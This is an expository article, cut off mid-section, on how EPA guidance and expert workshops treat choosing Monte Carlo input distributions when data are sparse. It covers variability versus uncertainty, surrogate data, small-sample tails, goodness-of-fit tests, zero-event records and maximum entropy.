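# Choosing Input Probability Distributions When Data Are Sparse or Absent

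## What EPA asks of an input distribution

Monte Carlo analysis runs a model many times with randomly drawn inputs, which gives a spread of results instead of a single answer. Regulators use it to estimate how much of a pollutant people take in. Each uncertain quantity in the model needs an input distribution, which sets out the values the quantity can take and how probable they are. Analysts often have to choose that distribution with little data. Between 1997 and 2001, after workshops with statisticians, toxicologists and engineers, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published its main advice on how to choose one.

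A one-line model is enough to show what the choice involves. The daily dose of a chemical that a person gets from drinking water is

dose = concentration × intake ÷ body weight

with the concentration in milligrams per litre, the intake in litres per day and the weight in kilograms. EPA's *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund* (2001), the manual for the federal programme that cleans up hazardous waste sites, has a longer version that also allows for how many days a year and how many years the person drinks the water. The traditional way to use such an equation is to put in one number for each quantity. If the water holds 0.07 milligrams per litre, and an adult drinks 2 litres a day and weighs 70 kilograms, the dose is 0.002 milligrams per kilogram per day.

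In a Monte Carlo analysis, a computer picks an intake and a weight at random from their distributions, calculates the dose, stores it and repeats the process. The first round might pick someone who drinks 2 litres and weighs 65 kilograms (a dose of 0.0022), and the second someone who drinks 1 litre and weighs 72 kilograms (0.0010). After perhaps 10,000 rounds, the stored doses form a distribution. EPA suggests picturing each round as one individual and all the rounds together as a population, but warns that these individuals are virtual and do not correspond to any particular person.

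The Superfund manual uses a lognormal distribution to illustrate tap water intake. The logarithm of a lognormal quantity follows the normal bell curve, so the quantity itself is always positive and its distribution stretches far to the right. With EPA's numbers (a mean of 6.86 and a standard deviation of 0.575 for the logarithm of millilitres per day), about half the population drinks more than a litre a day. A distribution is usually drawn as a density curve or a cumulative curve. The density curve is highest over the most likely values and shows the distribution's shape at a glance. The cumulative curve rises from 0 to 1, and its height at any value is the probability of that value or less, so percentiles can be read directly from it. The 90th percentile of intake, 2 litres a day, is the amount that 90 per cent of people do not exceed. The tails of a distribution are its far ends, where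 values are extreme and rare.

The manual's illustrative curve for adult body weight is a normal distribution with a mean of 71.7 kilograms and a standard deviation of 15.9 kilograms. If we combine it with this intake curve and assume that weight and water intake are unrelated, about 12 per cent of the simulated adults get more than the 0.002 that the single-number calculation gave. That puts the earlier answer near the 88th percentile, which nobody could have known from the single-number calculation alone.

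The result depends on the shape that the assessor picks. Suppose the lognormal for water is replaced with a normal distribution that has the same mean (1.12 litres) and standard deviation (0.70). Both give about 2.0 litres at the 90th percentile, but at the 99.9th the lognormal gives 5.6 litres and the normal 3.3. The normal also implies that more than 5 per cent of people drink a negative amount of water. Superfund managers generally base clean-up decisions on a "reasonable maximum exposure", which EPA places between the 90th and the 99.9th percentile of risk, so the decision depends on the part of the curve where the choice of shape matters most. EPA's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) notes that analysts typically have the least information about the tails of their inputs.

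All of EPA's advice distinguishes variability from uncertainty. Variability is real difference between people, places or times, such as differences in adult body weight. More measurements describe it better but don't reduce it. Uncertainty is lack of knowledge, such as not knowing the average concentration of a pollutant at a site, and more study may reduce it. The same data can involve both. A survey of how long workers spend indoors describes variability among workers, but because it covers a limited number of them, it also leaves uncertainty about the true average. A distribution can represent either, and readers of the results need to know which. The 95th percentile of dose is a highly exposed person's dose if the inputs describe variability, but a cautious estimate of one unknown dose if they describe uncertainty. If the assessor mixes the two without keeping track, the percentile is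 hard to interpret.

### The documents and their authority

*When and How Can You Specify a Probability Distribution When You Don't Know Much?* (Haimes, Barry and Lambert, 1994), the proceedings of an early workshop, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* rather than in an EPA publication, and is not binding. Library records for the proceedings list no sponsor. The visible link to EPA is Timothy Barry, who in 1997 worked in the agency's policy office and sat on the panel that drafted the *Guiding Principles*. The organisers sought a National Science Foundation grant for a follow-up workshop, which Grantome lists as *When and How Can You Specify a Probability Distribution*. The proceedings of that workshop, *A Survey of Approaches for Assessing and Managing the Risk of Extremes* (Bier, Haimes and colleagues, 1999), turned to extreme events.

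EPA's own series starts in May 1996, when its Risk Assessment Forum brought together Monte Carlo practitioners from inside and outside the agency. The Forum is a group of about thirty agency scientists that tries to settle difficult questions of method across EPA. The *Summary Report for the Workshop on Monte Carlo Analysis* (1996) records the discussion, and the panel that wrote the *Guiding Principles* in March 1997 drew heavily on it. The *Guiding Principles* contains sixteen numbered principles and an appendix on choosing distributions. EPA presents the principles as a minimum set and as preliminary guidance, and expects to revise them with experience.

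The most important document is EPA's *Policy for Use of Probabilistic Analysis in Risk Assessment*, which Deputy Administrator Fred Hansen signed on 15 May 1997. Until then, EPA's risk assessments had mostly used single numbers and described uncertainty in words. In the policy, EPA accepts Monte Carlo analysis as a viable tool "given adequate supporting data and credible assumptions" and sets eight conditions. In the covering memo, *Use of Probabilistic Techniques (Including Monte Carlo Analysis) in Risk Assessment*, Hansen (1997) told senior staff that an analysis must meet these conditions before the agency will accept it for further review.

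Under the heading "Legal effect", EPA states that the policy creates no legal rights or obligations, that it is not a binding norm, and that departures from it are no reason to delay an agency decision. An EPA reviewer can send back an analysis that ignores the policy's conditions, but a company that disagrees with EPA's own analysis cannot enforce them as law. The policy also does not require anyone to run a Monte Carlo analysis. EPA prefers to start with simple calculations and move to harder ones only if the decision calls for them.

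EPA had promised in its policy to hold further meetings to help develop distributions, and by the summer of 1997 a panel was drafting a framework for selecting them. A contractor, the Research Triangle Institute, tried the framework on drinking water intake, inhalation rate and the time people stay in one home. The trial raised two questions: how well the available data represented the people under assessment, and when an assessor should use the observed values directly instead of fitting a formula to them. Twenty-one experts from industry, universities, state agencies and the federal government discussed these questions at a workshop in New York on 21 and 22 April 1998.

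EPA's *Report of the Workshop on Selecting Input Distributions For Probabilistic Assessments* (1999), published the following January, is a contractor's record of the discussion. Every statement in it is the view of an individual participant, and according to its introduction, the report "does not represent Agency guidance". It is easy to misquote as EPA policy because it has an EPA number and cover. It is good evidence of what experienced practitioners thought in 1998, including where they disagreed.

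The 2001 Superfund manual is full guidance, but only for the Superfund programme. EPA put a draft out for public comment and then sent it to a panel of outside reviewers before issuing it. The manual also opens with a disclaimer that it is not a regulation, that it cannot impose legal requirements on EPA, the states or companies, and that EPA's decision makers may depart from it case by case. In practice it somewhat constrains the parties who pay for clean-ups, because EPA tells them to do the single-number calculation first and to submit a plan for review before they begin any probabilistic analysis.

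Although these documents are old, the 1997 conditions are still EPA's stated position. EPA last updated its web page for the 1997 policy on 1 August 2025, and the page has no notice of withdrawal or replacement. It also lists the Superfund manual among the agency's risk assessment resources. EPA's page for the New York report, dated 20 January 2026, described the report as an aid to developing guidance. The *Guiding Principles* are still available on a page last changed in August 2024. Only the 1996 summary has moved to the agency's archive. A later white paper from the Risk Assessment Forum, EPA (2014), is a general overview of the value of probabilistic methods, with examples of their use around the agency.

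### What "explained and justified" requires

The fifth of the eight conditions is the one about input distributions, and the New York workshop was based on it. For each input, EPA wants the report to include tables and graphs, including density and cumulative curves marked with the mean, the median or any other single value of interest. It wants variability and uncertainty kept separate where possible. It also states, "The selection of distributions is to be explained and justified."

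EPA does not define what counts as a sufficient justification. An assessor who writes "we chose a lognormal because earlier assessments did" has explained the choice, and the reviewer then decides whether the earlier practice justifies it. The condition makes the choice visible, so a reviewer can dispute it. Other conditions require the assessor to document all data and significant assumptions, discuss how well the data represent the population under study, and give enough detail for someone else to reproduce the results. Principle 12 adds statistics on how well a fitted curve matches the data, although EPA warns against choosing a curve on those statistics alone. Where a distribution comes from expert opinion, Principle 6 requires the analyst to be very explicit about that.

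EPA advises assessors to begin with a sensitivity analysis, varying the inputs to see which ones affect the result. Inputs that have little effect can stay as single numbers if the assessor identifies them and explains why. For the others, the assessor should also try different distribution shapes. In the water example, replacing the lognormal with a normal changed the top of the intake curve by more than two litres a day. A reviewer who saw that comparison would know that the lognormal needs a strong justification if the decision depends on the 99.9th percentile, but hardly any if it depends on the 90th.

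EPA acknowledges in Principle 10 that no analyst can characterise every uncertainty in the data and models. It asks analysts to state which uncertainties the analysis represents and which it leaves out, and to describe the omitted ones in words if numbers are not available.

### Principle 3: mechanism, bounds and skew

Principle 3 comes closest to a method. In its heading, EPA tells assessors to use data to inform the choice of distribution, but in the text below, it asks them to use all available information, qualitative as well as quantitative. This matters when data are scarce, because people usually know something about a quantity before they measure it. EPA lists questions to draw out that knowledge.

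The best starting point is the process that generates the values. The appendix to the *Guiding Principles* gives three examples. If a quantity is the product of many other random quantities, the lognormal is a sensible candidate, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and a sum of many independent terms tends towards the normal curve. If the quantity is the waiting time between events that happen at a constant rate, the exponential distribution fits the process. If it is the total of several such waiting times, the gamma distribution does. Such arguments can be made with very few observations, but they can also be wrong. The argument for the lognormal can fail if the factors in the product are few or closely linked, which is presumably why EPA speaks of selecting a lognormal "for testing".

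EPA next asks whether the quantity has bounds, such as whether it can be negative or has an upper limit. Its example is an absorption coefficient, the fraction of a chemical that passes into the body, which must lie between 0 and 1. EPA considers a lognormal an unreasonable choice here because it has no upper limit. How much harm it would do depends on its parameters. A lognormal with a median of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale would put about 8 per cent of cases above 1, which is impossible because the body can't absorb more of a chemical than is present.

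Bounds can also reveal a fault in a familiar distribution. In 10,000 draws, the normal distribution for adult body weight will produce about six adults who weigh less than 20 kilograms. Because the dose equation divides by weight, these impossible adults get some of the highest doses in the simulation. Participants in New York made the general point that the lower tail of an input can drive the upper tail of the result when the input is in a denominator.

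The remaining questions are about form. Is the quantity discrete, like the number of fish meals in a month, or continuous, like weight? Is its distribution symmetric or skewed, and if skewed, in which direction? Summary statistics can help answer these questions even without the raw data. For instance, a standard deviation about equal to the mean hints at an exponential distribution. Tap water intake is continuous, cannot be negative, and is skewed to the right because a few people drink far more than the average. These properties rule out the normal distribution and make the lognormal reasonable even before fitting, but the gamma distribution is also consistent with them.

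Under Principle 3, an assessor with limited data on an important quantity should "select the widest distributional family consistent with the state of knowledge" and then test whether the conclusions change with the shape. A family is all the distributions that share one formula. The rule is meant to keep a narrow curve from suggesting knowledge that nobody has, but it is hard to follow because EPA does not define "widest". The word could mean the family that allows the greatest variety of shapes, or the one that spreads its probability furthest. The second reading can give odd results. If an assessor knows only that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, the distribution with the largest variance puts half the probability on exactly 0 and half on exactly 1, which hardly anyone would accept as a description of ignorance. A flat curve over the same range has a third of that variance. The advice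 to try several shapes and report what happens is easier to apply and does not depend on the meaning of "widest".

### Why the advice concerns exposure factors

Nearly every example so far has been a quantity that a survey could record, such as body weight, water intake or hours spent indoors. EPA calls these quantities exposure factors, and most of this advice is about them. In the policy, EPA observes that Monte Carlo work on human health had mostly been limited to exposure assessment, and it excludes the relation between dose and harm in humans until there has been more study. Assessments of harm to wildlife and ecosystems are not restricted in this way. Four years later, the Superfund manual kept the restriction for human health assessments, allowing distributions for the exposure terms but keeping the toxicity term a single number.

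Starting with exposure is practical because assessors can measure how its inputs vary. They can weigh a sample of adults or ask them how long they have lived at their address. The spread in the results is real variability, so a further survey can show that the distribution was wrong. By contrast, assessors usually have to extrapolate a chemical's toxicity at low doses from much higher doses, often in animals, so a distribution for it would largely express uncertainty about the extrapolation.

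This affects what "little data" means in the EPA documents. The *Guiding Principles* include a table of quantities for which an assessor might reasonably borrow data from another population. It lists height, skin area, time in the shower, weekly working hours, and how much soil, fish and beef people eat. Measurements exist for all of these, but usually they come from the wrong region or decade, or from volunteers, or there are only a handful of them.

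## Small samples, borrowed data and tests of fit

An assessor who has measurements of a quantity can use them directly in a Monte Carlo model. With 50 measurements, the computer picks one at random in each round, and each has the same chance. This is an empirical distribution, and its cumulative curve is a staircase that rises by a fiftieth at every measurement. The assessor can instead fit a formula such as the lognormal to the 50 values and draw from the fitted curve, which is a parametric distribution. In the *Guiding Principles*, EPA reports no consensus among researchers on which is generally better.

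At the 1998 New York workshop, Timothy Barry showed how far a fitted distribution can differ from the empirical one. His example, in EPA's workshop report, uses 90 measurements of air exchange, the number of times an hour that fresh air replaces the air in a room. A fitted Weibull distribution (a flexible formula for positive quantities) had almost the same mean as the data, 0.68. But its 95th percentile was 1.65, against 1.36 in the data, and its 5th percentile was 0.09, against 0.13. The empirical distribution, which draws from the measurements themselves, reproduced both percentiles closely. That favours it if the aim is to reproduce the sample, but the assessor usually wants to describe rooms that nobody measured. Only four or five of the 90 measurements lie above the 95th percentile, so the gap could be due to a poor fit or to chance in the sample.

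An empirical distribution also stops at the largest measurement. If researchers measure 90 rooms and then another 90 from the same population, there is an even chance that the second group contains a new record. The chance that at least one of N further observations will exceed the highest of the first n is N/(N + n), because the highest of all N + n observations is equally likely to be any of them. A simulation that draws 10,000 times from the 90 measurements will never exceed the highest of them, whereas 10,000 more real rooms would have about a 99 per cent chance of including a higher value.

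Analysts can extend an empirical distribution beyond the data by adding a lowest and highest value that they consider plausible, or by fitting an exponential tail to the top 5 or 10 per cent of the data. The experts whom the agency surveyed before the workshop gave these methods little support. One pointed out that people choose an empirical distribution to avoid relying on judgement, but adding a maximum requires it. Yet according to the survey's summary, the same experts seemed comfortable with parametric distributions, which also extend beyond the data.

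According to EPA, the workshop experts generally saw the choice between empirical and parametric distributions as a matter of preference. They wanted no rigid guidance on it and were content for one assessment to use both. Some would use an empirical distribution when the data set is very large (one example had 12,000 values) or when no theory suggests a formula. Others liked parametric distributions because a formula summarizes the data in a few numbers and extends beyond the largest observation. One participant thought a formula was easier to defend at a public meeting or in court because it has some theoretical basis, but the group did not agree on this.

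That defence depends on how good the theory is. If a quantity is the product of many independent factors, there is reason to expect its tail to be lognormal as well as its middle. An assessor who picked the lognormal because it matched the middle of the data has no such reason, and the shape of the tail comes only from the formula.

### Beyond the largest observation

The experts disagreed about how much anyone knows beyond the highest measured value. One said that knowledge declines with distance from the data. Another replied that "when we go beyond the data, we know nothing". A third thought this too strong, because larger data sets of a similar kind can indicate how a tail behaves. Most or all supported some kind of extrapolation.

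Which expert is right depends on whether good data exist from a comparable case. An assessor with 40 body weights from one town knows a fair amount about the heaviest residents, because national surveys have weighed thousands of people. The second expert's position is hard to refute for a chemical that nobody has measured elsewhere.

The number of observations an assessor needs therefore depends on the percentile that matters. One expert in the survey gave the example of 100 independent observations, which have a probability of 0.99^100, or about 0.37, of including no value above the 99th percentile. It takes about 300 observations to be 95 per cent sure of seeing at least one. The same calculation gives 29 observations for the 90th percentile and almost 3,000 for the 99.9th. This is why the workshop concluded that the same data set can be adequate for the 90th percentile and inadequate for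 the 99th.

David Burmaster, a consultant who took part in the meeting, argued for formulas because high observations are scarce. He wrote in comments afterward that even in a sample of 1,000 people, values above the 95th percentile contain a lot of sampling error. A curve fitted to the well-measured middle might therefore describe the tail better than the few observations there. This is reasonable if the formula holds in the tail, but data from the middle cannot confirm that it does.

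Poor knowledge of the input tails does not always make the result unreliable. Several experts noted that a model can produce extreme outputs from inputs that are only moderately high. If three inputs are independent, about one simulated person in a thousand is above the 90th percentile on all three, and a model that multiplies the inputs gives that person a very high dose. The assessor may know the 90th percentile of each input quite well. This helps little when one input dominates the result, because the extreme outputs then depend mainly on that input's tail.

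### Nine PCB measurements

Christopher Frey, the engineer who chaired the workshop, used nine measurements of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, to show how uncertain a fitted curve can be. The method was the bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would change if somebody could collect the data again. It went as follows:

1. Frey fitted a lognormal to the nine concentrations by matching moments, which means choosing the parameters that give the curve the same mean and standard deviation as the data.
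2. A computer drew nine new values at random from the fitted lognormal, as if someone had taken nine more measurements.
3. It fitted another lognormal to those nine synthetic values.
4. After 2,000 rounds of steps 2 and 3, the spread of the 2,000 curves at each percentile gave an uncertainty band around the original curve.

The band was widest at the tails because an error in the estimated spread has more effect further from the median. Under a standard approximation for nine observations from a lognormal, the standard error of the estimated median, on the log scale, is about 0.33 times the standard deviation of the logarithm. It rises to 0.53 times at the 95th percentile and 0.67 times at the 99th. If the standard deviation of the logarithm were 0.8, the true median could plausibly be from 0.6 to 1.7 times the estimate, and the true 99th percentile from about a third of the estimate to nearly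 three times it.

Frey then did the same with a normal distribution. The band at the upper tail was narrower, but the lower tail ran below zero, as the normal curve for water intake did. The upper band narrowed because the normal distribution has a thinner upper tail. Frey had used the same nine measurements both times and knew no more about high concentrations. A bootstrap band covers the error from having only nine observations, but not the possibility that the assumed shape is wrong or that the samples came from unusually clean places.

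The nonparametric bootstrap draws nine values, with repeats allowed, from the nine measurements instead of from a fitted distribution. No resample can contain a value above the highest measurement, and about 35 per cent of resamples omit that measurement, so the method works better for a mean than for a high percentile.

Participants noted that the bands for two candidate distributions, such as the lognormal and the gamma, typically overlap at the upper percentiles, so a visible difference between the fitted tails may not be statistically significant. The difference can still affect the decision. In another example at the workshop, an analyst fitted several parametric and non-parametric distributions to data on soil ingestion, the amount of soil that people swallow. The clean-up goal, which is the concentration of a pollutant that may stay in the ground, changed by a factor of about two to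 three depending on the distribution. The choice of distribution could therefore change how much soil someone has to pay to remove.

The Superfund manual's appendix, *Sensitivity Analysis* (2001), gives a more extreme example, in which replacing a lognormal ingestion rate with a beta distribution (which has a fixed minimum and maximum) changes the 95th percentile of risk tenfold. The example is hypothetical and illustrates a result that calls for more work. The soil-ingestion case is better evidence because it began with data, although EPA's report does not give the numbers behind it.

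Ed Garvey, a consultant who attended as an observer, asked whether a factor of two or three in exposure was worth examining when the pollution source or the toxicity could be uncertain by orders of magnitude. An EPA participant replied that looking at exposure first was a policy choice. Garvey had a point, because a better intake curve hardly makes the true risk more certain if the toxicity could be wrong by a factor of 100. But Superfund assessments hold toxicity fixed, so the exposure inputs can still change the clean-up goal.

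### Borrowed data

The available measurements often come from a population or setting other than the one under assessment. These are called surrogate data. Principle 4 of the *Guiding Principles* allows assessors to build distributions from surrogate data if they can justify it. EPA wants them to note each difference between the two populations, consider which way it biases the data, and avoid unsupported assumptions about the bias. In EPA's example, measurements of arsenic in air near smelters will almost certainly overstate average exposure across the United States, but an assessor could use them for a high-end estimate. EPA also recommends collecting at least a few local measurements, since even a small number can show whether the borrowed distribution is reasonable.

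An issue paper for the New York workshop sorts surrogate data by how the surveyed population overlaps with the population being assessed. If the assessment concerns children and a national survey recorded everyone's age, the assessor can select the children's data. If it concerns children with asthma and the survey did not ask about asthma, the data include those children but the assessor cannot identify them. The weakest case is no overlap, such as Dutch data used for an American population. Some differences between the populations do not matter. Participants gave the example of a soil-ingestion survey that covered only women, which can represent a population of both sexes if soil ingestion does not depend on sex.

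California's environmental health agency needed to know how much fish anglers eat from their own catch, and it had a survey from Santa Monica Bay, which is salt water. Toxicologist Robert Blaisdell's team at the agency compared the results with a distribution for anglers around the Great Lakes and attributed the differences to the survey methods. That made the bay a plausible surrogate for a large freshwater lake, but probably a poor one for small lakes and ponds, which hold fewer fish. For these smaller waters, the agency suggested multiplying the Santa Monica figures by a fraction based on expert judgement, because few projects could afford their own survey. The Great Lakes comparison supports using the data for large lakes, but the estimates for smaller waters depend on the chosen fraction.

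Some mismatches have a statistical remedy. Suppose that adults in a survey drink 1.2 litres of water a day and children 0.5 litres, and that half the people in the survey are children. The survey mean is 0.85 litres. If only a quarter of the town's residents are children, the assessor can reweight the groups:

0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.03 litres

Taking a weighted average of two groups' statistics works for a mean and for the share of people above a fixed amount, but not for percentiles, because the weighted average of the groups' 95th percentiles is generally not the 95th percentile of the combined population.

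Time is a less obvious mismatch. Surveys of food and water usually cover a few days, but the risk from long exposure depends on an average over years. Someone who drinks a lot on Monday may drink little on Tuesday, so single days vary more than long-run averages do. The issue paper describes a correction by Wallace, Duan and Ziegenfus, who treat intake as lognormal and split the variance of its logarithm in two. One part, L, is lasting differences between people, and the other, S, is fluctuation from day to day. For an average over M days, the variance of the logarithm is

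V = L + ln[1 + (e^S − 1)/M]

If L = 0.3 and S = 0.5, V is 0.8 for single days and 0.302 for a whole year. The mean stays the same, but the 95th percentile falls from 2.9 to 2.1 times the mean. An assessor who used the one-day curve for long-term intake would put the 95th percentile almost 40 per cent too high. Estimating L and S requires a survey that measured at least some people more than once, and the survey should cover all the seasons.

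Maddalena and McKone (2002), in *Developing and Evaluating Distributions for Probabilistic Human Exposure Assessments*, a study for EPA, rank data by quality, from best to worst: direct measurements of the quantity, people's own reports of it, direct measurements of a surrogate, and people's reports of a surrogate. They also say that even a large amount of high-quality data cannot make up for a lack of relevance to the population. The same problem arises when test results for an AI system serve as a surrogate for its behaviour in use.

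Many of the New York experts disliked the word "representative", because almost no data set is fully representative of anything, and preferred to ask whether data were adequate or useful for the purpose. Frey's summary of the discussion suggests a test: "Are the data good enough to replace an assumption?" The assumption is whatever the assessor would otherwise use, usually a conventional number or a guess. Imperfect data may pass this test for one purpose but not another. According to EPA's report, the soil-ingestion data for children might be good enough to estimate a mean, but not a high-end value or a whole distribution. An assessor could use them to replace an assumed average but would still have to assume the upper tail.

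If data fail the test, the experts recommended collecting more data first. If that is impossible, a sensitivity analysis can show whether the mismatch affects the decision. Where the data could not be adjusted well, Blaisdell thought that openly admitting ignorance was often more credible than trying to quantify it. Some participants wanted any adjustment to err towards protecting public health, but the group mostly agreed that assessors should aim for accuracy and leave deliberate caution to the decision makers.

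### Testing the fit

Once an assessor has fitted a formula, a goodness-of-fit test can check whether the observed values could plausibly have come from it. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the staircase of the data with the cumulative curve of the proposed distribution. Its statistic, D, is the largest vertical gap between them:

D = max |Fₙ(x) − F(x)|

Here Fₙ(x) is the share of the n observations that are at or below x, and F(x) is the probability of a value at or below x under the proposed distribution. The analyst rejects the distribution if D is above a critical value. At the 5 per cent level, D would exceed the critical value in 5 per cent of samples if the proposed distribution were correct.

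Suppose we test whether the six observations 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8 fit a uniform distribution from 0 to 1. Its cumulative curve is the straight line F(x) = x. The largest gap between the line and the staircase occurs just below x = 0.5, where the line is almost at 0.5 but the staircase is at 1/6, or 0.167, because only one observation is lower. D is therefore 0.333. This is below the 5 per cent critical value for six observations, about 0.519, so the test does not reject the uniform distribution.

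Other shapes pass as well:

| Density between 0 and 1 | D | Result | Probability above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (uniform) | 0.333 | Passes | 10% |
| Straight-sided peak at 0.5 | 0.347 | Passes | 2% |
| Straight line rising from zero at 0 | 0.360 | Passes | 19% |
| Straight line falling to zero at 1 | 0.583 | Fails | 1% |

The test is of some use here because it rules out the falling line. But the three shapes that pass differ almost tenfold in the probability of a value above 0.9. An assessor who reported only that the uniform "was not rejected" would be correct but would omit that two other shapes also passed.

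A test of fit rejects few curves when the sample is small, because chance alone can produce large gaps between the data and the curve. With six observations, the staircase can be half the height of the graph away from the proposed curve before the curve fails. The largest gap allowed shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, to about 0.13 for 100 observations and 0.012 for 12,000. With 12,000 observations, a curve that is wrong by 1.5 percentage points at a single place will fail, even if the error is too small to matter to any decision. Maddalena and McKone plotted body weights from two national surveys, and the curves were smooth for the survey that weighed people and jagged for the one that asked people their weight, probably because people round their answers. With thousands of respondents, this rounding alone could make a good formula fail.

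One participant worried that strictly requiring distributions to pass a test of fit would discourage people from collecting data, since the easiest way to pass is to have very few data points.

EPA warns against running a long list of candidate distributions through software, picking the one with the best statistic and reporting that the test did not reject it. Extra parameters also improve the fit whether or not they are meaningful, so Burmaster recommended checking whether each one improves it enough to justify the added complexity. The usual critical values apply only if the analyst chose the distribution's parameters without looking at the data, as with the limits of 0 and 1 above. A curve fitted to the same observations passes too easily because it is already close to them. Lilliefors' test corrects for this when the proposed distribution is normal.

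The workshop unanimously preferred plots. To make a quantile plot, the analyst sorts the observations and plots them against the values expected under the proposed distribution. For six observations from the uniform distribution, these values are about 0.08, 0.25, 0.42, 0.58, 0.75 and 0.92. If the fit is perfect, the points lie on a straight line. In the example, the lowest observations are too high and the highest is too low, because the data bunch between 0.5 and 0.8. Unlike D alone, the plot shows where the uniform fits badly.

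The location of a misfit matters a great deal in risk assessment. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is most sensitive near the median, but the decision may depend on the 95th percentile. The Anderson–Darling test gives more weight to the tails. The experts were willing to keep a distribution that failed a test if a plot showed that the misfit was in an unimportant part of the range and the assessor explained this. They compared judging fit from a plot to reading X-rays, and suggested having several trained people look at each plot. With only six data points, however, even trained people have no more information to work with than the test uses.

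Lawrence Myers, a statistician at the Research Triangle Institute, argued for tests, preferring to defend a distribution with a quantitative method rather than a graph in an adversarial setting such as a courtroom. One of the experts in the earlier survey was concerned that professional judgement varies from person to person, while an agency that compares thousands of waste sites needs to treat them consistently. Others replied that parties to a dispute could try different tests until one gave the answer they wanted. Barry Ryan, an exposure scientist at Emory University, warned afterwards that if the agency set a required value, every fitted curve would soon be open to legal dispute.

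A numerical test result is easier to defend in court than a visual judgment of fit, but with six observations the other side could present a different distribution that passes the same test. Myers also mentioned a better kind of test, whose hypothesis is that the true distribution is "sufficiently close" to the proposed one, not identical to it. This would avoid rejecting a distribution over trivial differences when the sample is large, although someone would still have to decide how close is close enough. For the ordinary tests, Maddalena and McKone advise reviewers not to treat a pass as proof that a distribution is adequate or a failure as a fatal flaw.

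### Records with no events

Sometimes the record contains no example of the event that matters. Suppose an operator has carried out a procedure ten times without an accident, and a model needs the probability of an accident on the next run. The observed frequency is zero, so an empirical distribution made from the record would never produce an accident. The bootstrap does not help, because every resample also consists of ten safe runs, which gives an uncertainty band of zero width. Yet the risk could still be serious. If the true probability of an accident were 0.1 per run, the operator would complete ten runs without one 35 per cent of the time.

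One answer is an upper limit. If the runs are independent and the probability of an accident on each is p, the probability of ten safe runs is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

This is the exact 95 per cent upper confidence limit. If the true probability were any higher, a record this good would occur less than one time in 20. The reasoning is the same as in the example of 100 observations that all fall below the 99th percentile. The limit is a useful bound but not a distribution, because it does not show how likely the different values below 0.26 are.

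To get a distribution over the probability, the assessor has to start with a prior, which is a distribution that describes what the assessor believed before seeing the record. The usual choice is a beta distribution with two parameters, a and b. After n runs with no accidents, b increases by n, and the mean of the updated distribution is

a / (a + b + n)

A uniform prior, which treats all probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally likely, has a = b = 1. After ten safe runs, its mean is 1/12, or about 8 per cent. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, has a = b = ½ and puts more weight near 0 and 1. Its mean after the same ten runs is 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent. The 95th percentile of the updated distribution is 0.24 with the uniform prior and 0.17 with the Jeffreys prior.

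Statisticians use both priors as conventional ways to express knowing very little, but the answers differ by a factor of nearly two. A longer record of safe runs makes both means much smaller but leaves their ratio at about two. After 1,000 safe runs, the means are 1 in 1,002 and 1 in 2,002. A model that multiplies this probability by the size of a loss would give an expected loss about twice as large with one prior as with the other.

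An assessor who knows something about similar procedures can use a more informative prior. If accidents have happened in about one run in 100 elsewhere, a prior with a = 1 and b = 99 has a mean of 1 in 100, and ten safe runs lower it only to 1 in 110. The estimate depends almost entirely on the other procedures, so it is only as good as the case for using them as surrogates.

All these figures also assume that the probability stays the same from run to run and that somebody would have noticed an accident. If all ten runs took place in calm weather, the limit of 0.26 applies to calm weather, and the record contains no information about storms.

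## Maximum entropy as a rule for choosing a distribution

The uniform prior in the accident example follows one of the oldest rules in probability theory, now known as the principle of insufficient reason. Pierre-Simon Laplace held that if we have no reason to think one possibility more likely than another, we should treat them as equally likely. If we know only that a quantity lies between a minimum and a maximum, the principle gives a uniform distribution. *Whereof one cannot speak* (Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya) summarises Laplace's argument that any other curve would express information about which values are more likely, which by assumption we don't have.

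Laplace's principle does not cover cases where we know a little more, such as the average. The physicist Edwin Jaynes extended it to them in 1957, in a paper on statistical mechanics. His rule is to take all the distributions that agree with what we know and choose the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of how spread out the probability is. He described the result as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". The rule appeals to risk assessors because someone who has a range and an average but no data gets a definite formula and a reason for using it, and two assessors with the same information get the same formula.

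### Entropy

For a quantity with a limited number of possible values, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th value. It is zero if one value is certain and greatest if all the values are equally likely. Mishra (2002), in *Assigning probability distributions to input parameters of performance assessment models*, a report for the Swedish nuclear waste company SKB, describes a case with only two values. In earlier studies, SKB had given most inputs a "reasonable" value with probability 0.9 and a "pessimistic" value with probability 0.1. The entropy of that distribution is 0.33. Giving each value a probability of one half would raise it to 0.69, the maximum for two values, and make the pessimistic value five times as likely. SKB presumably thought the reasonable values more likely, and an assessor using Jaynes's rule would have to state that belief as a constraint.

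The formula comes from Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948. He wanted a measure of uncertainty that changes smoothly with the probabilities and increases with the number of possibilities when they are all equally likely. It also had to give the same total whether we settle a question in one step or in stages. For example, three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 have an entropy of 1.01. We could first find out whether the outcome is the most likely one (entropy 0.69). Half the time it isn't, and we then have to find out which of the other two it is (entropy 0.64). The total is 0.69 + ½ × 0.64, which is again 1.01. Apart from the choice of unit, Shannon's formula is the only one that meets these requirements.

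A counting argument leads to the same formula. Ten tosses of a coin can give five heads in 252 orders, but nine heads in only 10. In a long series, the logarithm of the number of orders, divided by the number of tosses, approaches the entropy of the frequencies. The distribution with the greatest entropy therefore describes the frequencies that can arise in the most ways. These frequencies are the most probable only if every order is equally likely, which again assumes the principle of insufficient reason.

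Jaynes often illustrated the rule with a die whose average over many rolls is 4.5 instead of the 3.5 expected of a fair die. Many sets of probabilities have that average. The set with the greatest entropy gives the faces from 1 to 6 probabilities of about 5, 8, 11, 17, 24 and 35 per cent. Each face from 2 to 6 is 1.45 times as likely as the next lower face.

### From constraints to a formula

For a continuous quantity with density f(x), an integral replaces the sum:

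h = −∫ f(x) ln f(x) dx

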